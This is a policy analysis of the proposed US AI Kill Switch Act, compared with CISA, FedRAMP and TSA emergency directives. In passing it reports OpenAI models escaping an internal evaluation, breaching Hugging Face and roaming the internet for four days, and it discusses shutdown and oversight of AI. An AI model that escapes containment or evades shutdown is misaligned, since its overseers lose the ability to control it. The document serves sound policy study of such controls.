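Once the company confirms compliance, the secretary must verify it through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another kind of forensic review. By contrast, no published account of the June order to Anthropic describes any check. But if a company keeps a model running and never sends a confirmation, the duty to verify does not arise, even though an inspection would be most useful then. The secretary could still open an investigation, subpoena documents and take sworn testimony. However, only the audit provision mentions on-site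 inspection, so the company might contest an inspector's right to enter a data centre before it had confirmed compliance.

The bill sets no deadline for the audit or for the report that the secretary must send to Congress on the incident, the company and the actions ordered. The report is due "upon an order", which could mean the same day or whenever the department finishes it.

### How a company could challenge an order

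The bill is much more exact about appeals. The table shows the timeline for an order that takes effect at noon on Monday, March 1, 2027, if the company uses all the time it has.

| Latest time | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday, March 1, noon | The order takes effect |
| Wednesday, March 3, noon | The company petitions the secretary for reconsideration |
| Monday, March 8, noon | The secretary decides, and silence counts as refusal |
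| Friday, April 30 | The company petitions the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |

A petition to the secretary does not suspend the order. US aviation law allows the same 48 hours and five days for contesting an emergency order. Under H.R. 9917, though, the department that issued the order would also decide the petition, and it could reject the company's arguments by not answering them. If it did, a court would have only the reasons for the original order to examine.

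A company has 60 days from the order to go to court, so if it waits for the secretary's answer, it has about 53 left. The bill does not require it to wait. It could go to court the day the order is issued and ask for a stay, which the bill neither provides for nor forbids. This may be the only challenge fast enough to help a company that depends on one model.

Only the company that received the order has this right of review. A customer such as Legion LegalTech, the startup that sued over the loss of Fable 5, would need another legal basis to challenge the order. Lieu criticised the June order for lacking defined thresholds, and his bill defines when the secretary may stop a model. However, the bill sets no expiry date for such an order and does not say what a company must show to have it lifted.

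### What defiance would cost

A company that breached its ordinary duties under the bill could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day. The maximum is $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, including the duties to preserve records and notify users. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives the higher figure as a maximum "per violation", but under the bill's daily penalty a long refusal could cost far more. The secretary must offer the company a hearing before fining it and consider its good faith and whether it disclosed the violation itself.

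A company that ignored an order for the seven days that reconsideration can take would owe at most $140 million (7 × $20 million). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. For a company of that size, the fine for the whole week would be less than one day's revenue. If the forbidden model brought in more than about 11% of that revenue, it would earn more each day than the maximum daily fine, before the cost of running it. For a company that only just met the revenue condition of $500 million a year, the same $140 million would be 28% of annual revenue.

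Besides the fine, the bill lets the secretary ask the attorney general to sue, even before a violation has happened. A company that disobeyed a resulting injunction would be in contempt of court, which is probably a more serious threat to the richest companies than the fine. The bill contains no criminal penalties, unlike the export law behind the June order.

One clause could cancel the penalties by treating a violation as never having happened if it results from a "technical defect" that is corrected within 30 days of its discovery. Lawyers often use "technical defect" for errors of form, such as a missing signature, and the sponsors may have meant only that. But in a bill about technical systems, the phrase fits a software fault at least as well. Suppose a company confirms a shutdown, and the next day its engineers find a copy of the model still answering requests on a partner's cloud.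 If they took 29 days to turn it off, the company could claim to have violated nothing, though the maximum fine for that period would otherwise be $580 million. Excluding emergency orders from this clause would remove the ambiguity.

### The two incidents behind the bill

In their announcement, the sponsors present the bill as a response to the Anthropic episode and the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI models. It is doubtful whether the secretary could have issued an order in either case.

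The bill covers its four kinds of incident only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach occurred during an internal evaluation. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* concludes that the bill excludes the scenarios that prompted it. That conclusion can reasonably be disputed, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that everything its models did was part of a test that went wrong. Officials would have had to resolve this while the intrusion was still going on.

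Even if the testing exclusion had not applied, OpenAI might not have counted as a covered entity. The bill covers a company only for technology it offers to others, and Roll Call reported that the attack combined a GPT model with one that OpenAI had not yet released. A model launched in 2026 also had no revenue from 2025. Congress could fix most of these gaps by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment and by covering any model that a qualifying company runs, whether or not the model has customers.

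The Anthropic case fits the bill's definition even less well. No one had died, no one had reported $100 million in damage, and Fable 5 had followed requests from Amazon's researchers rather than a goal of its own. The researchers were also testing the model. Unless officials had evidence of something worse, the secretary could not have found that a covered incident had occurred. The Commerce Department could still have sent its letter, because the bill does not change export law.

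### Models that the military uses

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) directs defence and intelligence agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company is able to disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. The agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. H.R. 9917, by contrast, would require covered companies to be able to stop their models, with no exception for models used by the military.

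The conflict depends partly on whether the memorandum's phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" applies to disabling a system as well as modifying it, which is unclear. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), applies the requirement for prior approval to both. On that reading, a company could obey a DHS order without breaching the policy, since the order would count as government approval. But the company would still have a switch it could use without approval, which is what the memorandum is meant to prevent.

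An act of Congress would prevail over a memorandum, but a company could still lose its military contracts for having the capability that the act required. One way to avoid this would be to run military copies on separate machines that the government controls and to state in the law who may stop them. The bill does not require the homeland security secretary to consult the Pentagon, so officials there might learn of a shutdown only when the company notified its users.

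### Speed, abuse and disruption

A federal order would be slow compared with an attack by software. OpenAI's responders now have 30 minutes to dismiss an alarm about a dangerous agent before they must pause it, according to Axios, and the company wants to fully automate shutdowns for severe problems. Before issuing an order under the bill, officials would have to learn of the incident, consult two other departments and decide that it met the legal definition. The OpenAI models roamed the internet for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Four days would have been long enough to issue an order, but the 15-day reporting deadline would not have ensured that anyone in government knew of the incident in time.

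Supporters answer that the response would be even slower without preparation. The campaign group ControlAI argued in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, written before the bill, that it could take hours, days or longer to reach the right people at a company and persuade them to act. This is a good argument for the standing capability, which a company could use immediately on its own initiative. It is a weaker argument for the order, which would mainly be used against a company that knew about a problem and refused to stop.

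Other critics fear that officials would use the power too readily. In *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Charles (2026) objected that the government could shut down AI technology on a whim. According to CyberScoop, the bill gives CISA far too much discretion, and revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is. Lieu replies that the federal government already has a cruder power, with no thresholds or intermediate steps. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a similar complaint by Rozenshtein, that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

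On this point the bill is better than current law. An official would have to identify an incident, choose a proportionate response, tell Congress and defend the decision in court if the company sued. But the definition of lost control is loose enough that a determined official could treat ordinary misbehaviour as an incident. An administration that could not meet the bill's test could also still use export law instead.

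The most detailed criticism concerns the businesses and public services that rely on AI. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised concerns about continuity for companies whose software runs on these models. CyberScoop argues that a mandatory kill switch would deliberately build a point of failure into banking, power and water systems, and that foreign governments will avoid American AI agents if Washington can turn them off. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the National Security Agency developed in 1993. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece by lawyers and technologists, also warns of new dangers to infrastructure and favors rigorous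 testing, security by design and resilience instead.

The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weak in one respect, because the bill would not give the government its own access to a model. Anthropic also showed in June that a provider can already cut off a hosted model worldwide. Still, a system built to stop everything quickly would be a tempting target for an intruder or a disgruntled employee, so companies would have to guard it closely. Bhargava adds that the capability would be costly to build and that some existing technology lacks it.

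Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, replies in the sponsors' announcement that companies that can stop their agents will win customers in high-stakes markets. TechTarget offers some evidence for this, reporting that some businesses already ask their AI suppliers for similar controls. Lieu also stresses that a full shutdown would be a last resort, but the bill's text only partly supports this. CISA must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rule on shutdown capability, but the secretary has no such duty when issuing an order. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill does not mention the harm the shutdown itself might do. Requiring the secretary to weigh that harm, or to give hospitals and utilities time to switch to a backup, would answer much of this criticism.

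### The other bills

On June 25, Moran introduced a separate bill, H.R. 9477, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Developers of the models it covers would have to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering it. The department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* puts the penalty for failing to report at up to $2 million per violation, with each further day a separate offence. If both of Moran's bills passed unchanged, a company might have to report the same event to Commerce within seven days and to Homeland Security within 15. The shorter deadline would partly fix the delay in H.R. 9917, provided the two departments shared the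 reports.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three other proposals that would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department power to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, began in July as a national standard for transparency, outside audits and incident reports, and would have barred states from adding obligations in those areas. Trahan's revised outline of November 19 would keep stronger state laws in force. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy,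 would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

| Proposal | What the government could order | Timing | How it would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Suspension or shutdown after an incident | Company reports within 15 days; no fixed compliance window | Audit or inspection after the company confirms |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Reports to Commerce | 7 days, then 48 hours to notify Congress | Review of companies' reports |
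| FRONTIER Act, revised outline | A block on a dangerous model | Evaluation of advanced models | Evaluations and outside audits |
| MONITOR Act | Refusal of approval to release | Before release | Evaluation by the regulator |
| SAFE AI Act draft | A block, or limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start after 18 months | Government evaluators inside companies |

The power to block a model before release would have addressed the government's worry about Fable 5 better than H.R. 9917 would, because a regulator could act on a dangerous capability without waiting for an incident. It would be less useful against a model that passed its evaluation and misbehaved months later, when other businesses already depended on it. The evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act draft could help in both cases because they would already know a company's systems when an order arrived, while an inspector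 sent under H.R. 9917 would have to learn them first.

### Prospects in December 2026

H.R. 9917 is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants the House to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January, and told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that this "can be done". But Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer and none had reached the House floor by mid-September. That same week, Republican Senator John Kennedy was planning his own kill switch bill, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on it or on two other Senate AI proposals.

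Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu will then be in a stronger position. On November 18, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber, and they will control the House from January. He is also drafting a broader bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure. Broadband Breakfast reports that he would reject any federal law that prevented states from setting stricter standards.

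## US cybersecurity directives to federal agencies and their cloud providers

The AI Kill Switch Act would give CISA power over AI companies. CISA already issues "emergency directives" to civilian federal agencies when a flaw in their equipment or software puts them in serious danger. Between September 2025 and April 2026, it ordered agencies three times to find and repair Cisco network equipment, with some deadlines only a day away. It also checked the agencies' confirmations and announced that some were wrong.

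### Who has to obey

The power comes from section 3553(h) of title 44 of the US Code, as set out in *ED 25-03*, CISA's September 2025 directive on Cisco firewalls. The section lets the secretary of homeland security order the head of an agency to take "any lawful action" to protect an information system, and another law delegates this power to CISA's director. The power applies when a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or incident poses a substantial threat to an agency's information security. CISA can therefore act on a flaw that nobody has exploited yet, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would make the government wait for an incident. Agencies must comply, but the power doesn't extend to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or national security systems.

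By law, CISA can send such a directive only to the heads of agencies, not to private companies. The law does cover systems that someone else runs on an agency's behalf, such as a government database on a commercial cloud, so the agency has to find out whether the cloud company has done what CISA ordered. For most large clouds, it asks through FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which approves the security of cloud services for government use. The company's own obligations come from its contracts and FedRAMP's rules, not from CISA, and it can lose federal customers if it ignores them.

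Under this law, CISA could probably order every civilian agency to disconnect from a hosted AI model, but the provider could continue serving everyone else.

### A one-day order about firewalls

A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, so an intruder who takes one over can watch or redirect much of that traffic. On September 25, 2025, CISA warned that skilled attackers were exploiting previously unknown flaws in Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliances (ASA), a widely used line of firewalls. The attackers were also altering the memory that holds the start-up code to keep their access after a restart or software upgrade. Some of Cisco's Firepower devices had the same flaws.

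| Deadline | What agencies had to do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Identify every affected device |
| September 26, 11:59 p.m. | Copy the memory of each internet-facing ASA hardware device and send the file to CISA |
| September 26, 11:59 p.m. | Install Cisco's updates, on ASA hardware only after a clean result |
| September 30 | Permanently disconnect hardware that Cisco would no longer support |
| October 2, 11:59 p.m. | Send CISA a full inventory, with the action taken and the result |

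CISA's analysis service examined the memory files, so agencies did not have to judge for themselves whether intruders had got in. If the result was "Compromise Detected", the agency had to disconnect the device from its network at once but leave the power on, then report to CISA and work with it to remove the intruder. An agency could temporarily keep an old device that an essential task depended on, but it had to update the device by Friday night, explain the need to CISA and plan the device's retirement.

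The directive set a deadline of 11:59 p.m. on September 26, which was far more exact than the AI Kill Switch Act's "as soon as practicable" and left no room for dispute about when time had run out. CISA also supplied a template for the report so that it could compare agencies' answers.

### Why the evidence comes first

CISA's *Supplemental Direction ED 25-03* lists the commands for copying a device's memory and warns engineers to follow them exactly, because the attackers had set traps that destroyed evidence. On an infected device, even pressing the tab key to complete a command could cause a crash. CISA also told engineers not to block the attackers' internet addresses without asking first, because the attackers were watching for changes and could quickly move to other machines.

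An engineer first read the device's count of how many times it had checked its own memory, waited at least five minutes and read the count again. It should rise by one a minute, and if it did not, something had probably interfered with the check. The engineer then searched the memory for a sequence of bytes belonging to the attackers' software and saved all the results on a separate machine. After that, the engineer restarted the device and deliberately crashed it, which made it write the contents of its memory to a file called a core dump. The engineer also copied a section of memory. CISA recommended computing that copy's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, before and after moving it off the device.

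The engineer could install the update only after CISA had returned a result. An update replaces software that an attacker may have altered, which also erases the traces of the alteration. If a device is disconnected but left running, attackers can't reach it and investigators can still examine its memory. Closing an AI provider's gateways before cutting the power would serve the same purpose.

The restart before the core dump seems to break this rule, but CISA wanted it because it gave the best chance of capturing a complete file. The loss was probably tolerable because the attackers had built their software to survive a restart and the engineer had already saved the output of the earlier commands. The right sequence depends on what investigators are looking for, so an agency needs technical staff to write it before the order goes out.

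### Devices marked "patched"

CISA compared the agencies' reports with the software versions that fixed the flaws. On November 12, six weeks after the reports were due, it announced that agencies had marked some devices "patched" after updating them to versions that were still vulnerable. The Record's *Federal agencies not fully patching vulnerable Cisco devices amid ‘active exploitation’* reports that attackers were exploiting those versions inside federal agencies at the time. CISA did not publish the number of agencies or devices involved, and it did not answer The Record's question about whether attackers had already broken in.

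The errors seem to have been unintentional. According to CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* (2025), several organisations believed they had installed the necessary updates when they had not. In September CISA had asked for "the latest" updates from Cisco without naming version numbers, and SecurityWeek reported that some agencies could not find them. CISA then published a list of the minimum safe versions. If the original order had included that list, an engineer could have caught the mistake in September by comparing the installed version number with the listed minimum.

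The only published figures cover other groups of devices. The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for insecure machines, found about 48,000 unpatched Cisco devices in early October and a little over 32,000 by mid-November, according to Help Net Security's *“Patched” but still exposed*. Most were in the United States, but the count does not separate federal devices from private ones. The Record reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks had seen attackers target 12 internet addresses used by federal agencies, but an agency can have many devices behind one address.

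CISA promised to follow up with every agency where it had found the problem. It could find the problem without visiting the agencies, presumably because their reports listed each device's software version as well as marking it "patched". Reports that stated only whether the work was finished would have hidden the error.

### A correct update that was not enough

Updating to the right version did not always remove the attackers either. On April 23, 2026, CISA revealed that they had broken into a Cisco Firepower device at an unnamed federal agency before the September directive. They had left behind malware called Firestarter, which they used in March 2026 to return without needing the original flaws, according to The Record's *CISA: US agency breached through Cisco vulnerability*. CISA discovered the breach when its own monitoring picked up suspicious connections from the device.

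In September, CISA had expected a security feature of the Firepower devices to detect the tampering it then knew about. Cisco found Firestarter elsewhere, in the operating system underneath the firewall software, where it survived an upgrade to the versions released in September. An agency could therefore have followed the first directive in full and reported this accurately while an intruder still had access.

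Firestarter also made it much harder to repair a device without losing evidence. Whenever someone shut down or restarted the device normally, the malware copied itself back into the start-up instructions just before the device went off. Help Net Security's *New Cisco firewall malware can only be killed by pulling the plug* explains that only a sudden loss of power prevented this. Cutting the power also erases the memory that investigators need, so CISA told agencies not to unplug, restart or update anything until they had collected the evidence and spoken to CISA.

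The revised directive came seven months after the first order and repeated most of its steps. It gave agencies until the end of the next day, April 24, to submit memory files and install the new updates. SecurityWeek reported that they then had until April 30 to reset the devices by cutting the power. They also had to send CISA another inventory by May 1.

### Directive 26-03 and the logs

On February 25, 2026, CISA issued another directive, about Cisco's SD-WAN products, which manage traffic between an organisation's sites. One flaw had the maximum severity score of 10 because an attacker could gain administrator privileges without logging in. Agencies had to report an initial inventory by 11:59 p.m. the next day and install updates by 5 p.m. on February 27, MeriTalk reported. The Department of Homeland Security had been shut down since February 14 in a budget dispute, so some CISA staff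 handling the emergency were working without pay.

The sequence was similar to the one in September, with more attention to logs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws*, agencies had to set the devices to store their logs elsewhere, collect evidence, install the updates and then search for intruders. If an agency found that an attacker had gained full control, it had to rebuild the system. The logs had to be stored elsewhere because an intruder with administrator privileges can delete those on the device.

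On March 11, CISA extended the order to require agencies to send logs to a central store that CISA runs, including logs from systems that other companies hosted for them, and to report that they had done so, according to CISA (2026). The last reports were due on March 23. CISA could then search for the same attacker across many agencies without relying on what each agency reported. An AI provider's logs would be harder to collect this way because they contain customers' conversations.

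### Three days to repair

On June 10, 2026, CISA turned much of this practice into a permanent rule. Binding Operational Directive 26-04 is a standing instruction to civilian agencies, so it doesn't depend on an emergency. It sorts software flaws by four questions:

- whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet
- whether CISA lists the flaw as one that attackers are known to exploit
- whether an attacker could automate every step of the attack
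- whether a successful attack gives total control of the machine or only partial control

Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, said agencies must fix a flaw within three days if it meets three or more of these criteria. CyberScoop reported that if the flaw meets all four, the agency must also carry out a "forensic triage", a quick investigation of whether anyone has already broken in.

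CISA's guidance suggests a timetable for that investigation, summarised by Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. It starts when CISA adds the flaw to its list. Within two hours, the agency works out whether it is affected and sets up communications that don't use the suspect systems. Between hours 2 and 24, it saves data that would be lost if a machine were switched off, and installs the critical updates only after collecting all the evidence it needs. This order lets the agency preserve evidence even when the updates can't wait more than a day. The agency starts isolating affected systems from hour 6, analyses the evidence on the second day and writes a report on the third.

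Butera said the three-day deadline was necessary because AI now helps attackers find and exploit flaws, and defenders "cannot afford to take weeks" over systems that software can attack by itself. He also thought agencies could meet it. "That is why we didn't choose, for example, a 24-hour deadline," he told reporters, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. CISA had found that only 1% of the agencies' flaws needed repair within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Butera conceded that this triage would be new to some agencies and offered CISA's help.

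*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" because they assume that a repair already exists. It adds that attackers may be using a flaw before CISA lists it, and that agencies may lack the information to answer the questions about automation and control. Cybersecurity Dive notes that a software maker sometimes needs more than three days to write a repair, and that an agency that must either repair or disconnect a machine could lose a critical system in the meantime.

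The evidence does not yet show who is right, and agencies do not have to start meeting the deadlines until December 7, 2026, after a 180-day preparation period. The 1% figure suggests that the overall workload is manageable, but the objection about missing repairs still stands, since a single unrepairable flaw in an essential system would be enough to cause trouble. The Cisco directives also give reason for caution, because some agencies appeared to meet a one-day deadline but had installed the wrong version.

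### Getting the message to cloud providers

On September 26, 2025, the day after CISA's first Cisco directive, FedRAMP emailed all the cloud providers it had authorised. It asked them to check for affected devices and post their answers for their government customers by October 2. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 25-03* (2025) told agencies to assume that a provider was unaffected if it did not respond, which would include a provider that never read the email.

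This was a bad assumption because many of the messages had never arrived, as FedRAMP acknowledged when it proposed new contact rules that autumn. Many providers had let their security addresses go out of date or required senders to register on a customer website first. An agency following the instructions would have recorded these providers as safe, even though they might not have known about the directive.

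FedRAMP's new rules took effect on January 5, 2026. Providers must keep an email address that FedRAMP can reach without logging in or solving a CAPTCHA, and they must pass emergency messages to a senior security official. The rules also set default deadlines for estimating when the problem will be resolved, based on how much harm a failure of the service could do to the government. An emergency message can set a shorter deadline. FedRAMP tested the system on March 9 by writing to all 635 cloud services on its list. *Testing Readiness* (FedRAMP, 2026) reports the results.

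| Possible harm | Default deadline | Answered in March | On time, among those that answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 hours | 88% | 88% |
| Moderate | 3 p.m. on the second business day | 77% | 91% |
| Low | 3 p.m. on the third business day | 80% | 98% |
| All services | | 80% | 93% |

Multiplying the last two columns shows that only about 74% of all services answered on time, and about 77% of those where a failure would do the most harm, even though FedRAMP had announced the test in advance. FedRAMP nonetheless concluded that the system was working as intended.

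Penalties helped get providers to respond. From July 1, a provider that failed a test could be removed from FedRAMP's list and barred from returning for three months. In the July test, 652 services (99%) responded. FedRAMP (2026) publicly named the ten that did not, including services from Accenture, Forcepoint and CGI Federal. It had sent each of them up to five emails and asked their government customers to help reach them. The ten had until August 4 to present a plan or lose their authorisation.

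But FedRAMP's *Emergency Test* (2026) was also easier, because it gave providers a week to answer. The 99% response is therefore weak evidence of how many would react within 12 hours. Some of the 652 were still late, and FedRAMP has not yet published each provider's response time. It announced a further test in November and had posted no result by early December.

In real emergencies, FedRAMP has set shorter deadlines than CISA but asked for less evidence. On the evening of February 25, FedRAMP's *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026) gave providers until 5 p.m. on February 27 to install the updates and report back. It required the updates but only recommended collecting logs first. The April notice about the Firestarter malware required providers to check their devices for signs of it, update the clean ones by April 24 and unplug them by April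 29, but sending memory files to CISA was optional (FedRAMP, 2026). If a provider's check missed the malware, unplugging the device would have erased much of the evidence that a better investigator could have used.

CISA's three-day rule affects the same companies indirectly. It binds contractors only if their contracts include it, but FedRAMP will require providers to follow matching rules from December 7, 2026, and will revoke the authorisation of any service that still doesn't follow them after March 7, 2027 (FedRAMP, 2026). Before CISA acted, FedRAMP had planned to give providers until January 2028.

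### AI providers and what carries over

By mid-2025 FedRAMP had authorised three services that supply AI models, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, to handle the most sensitive category of unclassified government data. Anthropic offered Claude to agencies through the Amazon and Google services. An emergency message about one of these models would therefore go to the cloud company, which might not have trained the model. The cloud company could close its own service but would not control the developer's other copies of the model.

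Much of the procedure would work for an AI provider. An agency could test the provider's emergency contact every few months, set an exact deadline, state which evidence to save before any shutdown, and supply a confirmation form. It should also treat silence as a failure to respond. None of this requires new technology, and CISA could take most of it from its own directives.

Checking that a model has stopped would be much harder than checking a firewall. A firewall is a particular machine on an agency's list, and CISA can compare its software version with the required one. For a model, an inspector has to establish that it is not running on any machine, including ones missing from the company's list. The Cisco checks had a milder form of this problem, since CISA could spot a wrong version on a device that an agency had reported but could not spot a device that the agency had forgotten. Outside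 scans like Shadowserver's can find some forgotten firewalls because firewalls face the internet, but the scans would miss a model that only the company's staff use.

The two kinds of order also create different incentives to report truthfully. An agency gains nothing by leaving its own firewall open to foreign hackers, and the false reports in November were apparently mistakes. An AI provider under a shutdown order loses revenue every hour and may believe the order is wrong. CISA found the mistakes because details in the agencies' reports contradicted the reports' conclusions. A provider's confirmation could include similar details, such as every cluster and partner cloud that had held the model and the time each one stopped.

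## Security directives to US pipeline and rail companies

CISA's emergency directives bind only federal agencies. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is also part of the Department of Homeland Security, can issue emergency orders to private companies without first seeking public comment. TSA is responsible for pipeline and rail security as well as airline passenger screening, and since 2021 it has used this power to make pipeline and rail companies protect their computers. These orders require protective measures rather than a shutdown, but they are the closest American precedent for the power that the AI Kill Switch Act would give the department.

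### Colonial Pipeline and the emergency power

In May 2021 criminals infected the Colonial Pipeline Company's office computers with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company shut down the pipeline for six days as a precaution. Panic buying then caused shortages at many filling stations along the East Coast, according to *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Pipeline Security Directives* (2022), a briefing by Dragos, which sells security services to pipeline operators. Until then the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had published only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines and did not track which companies followed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

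TSA relied on section 114(l)(2) of title 49 of the US Code, which requires its administrator to issue a directive without public comment after determining that it "must be issued immediately in order to protect transportation security". The administrator does not need the homeland security secretary's approval and can disregard any executive order that requires a cost-benefit analysis. Like CISA, the administrator can act before anything has gone wrong.

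A directive lapses after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board ratifies it. The Board's members are the secretaries of homeland security, transportation, defense and the treasury, the attorney general, the director of national intelligence (or their deputies), and a representative of the National Security Council. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, they should decide within 30 days. They ratified the first pipeline directive after 38 days and the second after 29, according to the dates in the Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021). The Board can stop a directive that other departments consider unwise, but it is not an independent check on the government, because every member belongs to the executive branch and the chair is the secretary of homeland security, whose department includes TSA.

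### The first directive

TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021) took effect on May 28, 2021, three weeks after the attack. It applied to the owners of about 100 pipeline systems and gas facilities, whom TSA had told that their systems or facilities were critical.

| Deadline | What the company had to do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Confirm by email that it had received the directive, and tell TSA about any measure it could not carry out |
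| 12 hours after identifying an incident | Report the incident to CISA |
| 7 days | Name a cybersecurity coordinator and at least one alternate |
| 30 days | Send TSA and CISA a self-assessment, with a timetable for closing any gaps |

The coordinator had to be reachable at any hour and eligible for a security clearance, presumably so that officials could share classified intelligence about an attack. For the self-assessment, the company used a TSA form to compare its practices with the agency's 2018 guidelines.

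Pipeline companies had to report an incident "as soon as practicable, but no later than 12 hours" after identifying it. A company that did not yet have all the facts had to report what it knew and add the rest later. It could not wait until it understood the cause, because the definition of an incident included events still under investigation. The AI Kill Switch Act uses only "as soon as practicable" for its duties after an order.

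Companies could send TSA comments on the directive, but this did not delay it. They could also propose a different measure if they could not carry out the one ordered. The directive did not require companies to preserve evidence. Their reports had to include any malicious software or internet addresses they had found, but they could then wipe the infected machine.

### Technical orders that did not fit the equipment

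TSA issued a second directive on July 19, 2021, three weeks after the self-assessments were due. It required operators to adopt specified defences against attack, plan how to keep the pipeline running during an intrusion, and have an outside party review their network design every year. People close to the operators told CSO, a computer security publication, that the speed surprised them, because TSA had said a week earlier that the directive was still many weeks away.

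The directive's text was confidential. Companies could obtain copies but faced restrictions on showing them to contractors and suppliers, whose help they often needed to change their equipment. According to CSO's sources, the directive covered malware protection, network separation and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). It also required companies to change all their passwords.

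The password rule caused particular trouble. Dragos reports that companies had 120 days to reset the passwords on all their operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Password resets are routine in an office, but many industrial controllers cannot support them, and on others they can interrupt operations or create a safety hazard. Operators also have to test changes thoroughly and often make them only during planned maintenance, which may be impossible in midwinter when homes need gas. Some operators had only a dozen employees, and the largest had enormous numbers of devices to update.

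Dragos has a commercial interest in how regulators treat industrial systems, but the law firm blog Data Protection Report (2022) also wrote that the industry had told TSA many of the requirements were unworkable in companies' particular systems. Companies could ask to use alternatives, which reduced the danger, but TSA had to review each company's requests separately.

Prescribing a method sometimes makes sense. Nextgov's *TSA's New Cybersecurity Rules for Pipelines to Be Kept on Need-to-Know Basis* (2021) covered a congressional hearing held the week of the second directive. Robert Lee, chief executive of Dragos, praised a separate White House effort with electricity companies because the government had explained what it wanted and why without dictating the solution. Kemba Walden, a Microsoft lawyer, thought Congress should require widely accepted measures such as multi-factor authentication.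 Both views are reasonable. One rule can cover office logins, which are similar everywhere, but the controls of two pipelines may have little in common.

### The 2022 rewrite

TSA showed the industry a draft of a new version of the directive before issuing it, and the trade association GPA Midstream (2022) sent comments in June. The final version took effect on July 27, 2022. TSA (2022) described its measures as "performance-based" rather than prescriptive.

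Companies now had to identify their critical computer systems, separate their networks, control access, monitor for intruders and install security updates according to risk. Each company decided how to do this and had to submit a plan with its methods and schedule to TSA within 90 days, by October 25. This let operators schedule risky changes for maintenance periods.

The new approach was slow to take effect. TSA had no deadline for approving the plans, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2022). Until TSA approved its plan, a company had to keep following the older technical measures. It then had 60 days to submit a programme for testing whether the new measures worked.

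### How TSA checked compliance

An approved plan gives inspectors a specific standard to check a company's systems against. In July 2023 TSA also began requiring pipeline companies to submit an annual assessment plan for approval and report the previous year's results. They must assess all their security measures at least once every three years and test at least two objectives of their incident response plans each year, according to TSA (2023). Under TSA's *SD Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024), a company that hires someone else to run its security remains solely responsible for compliance.

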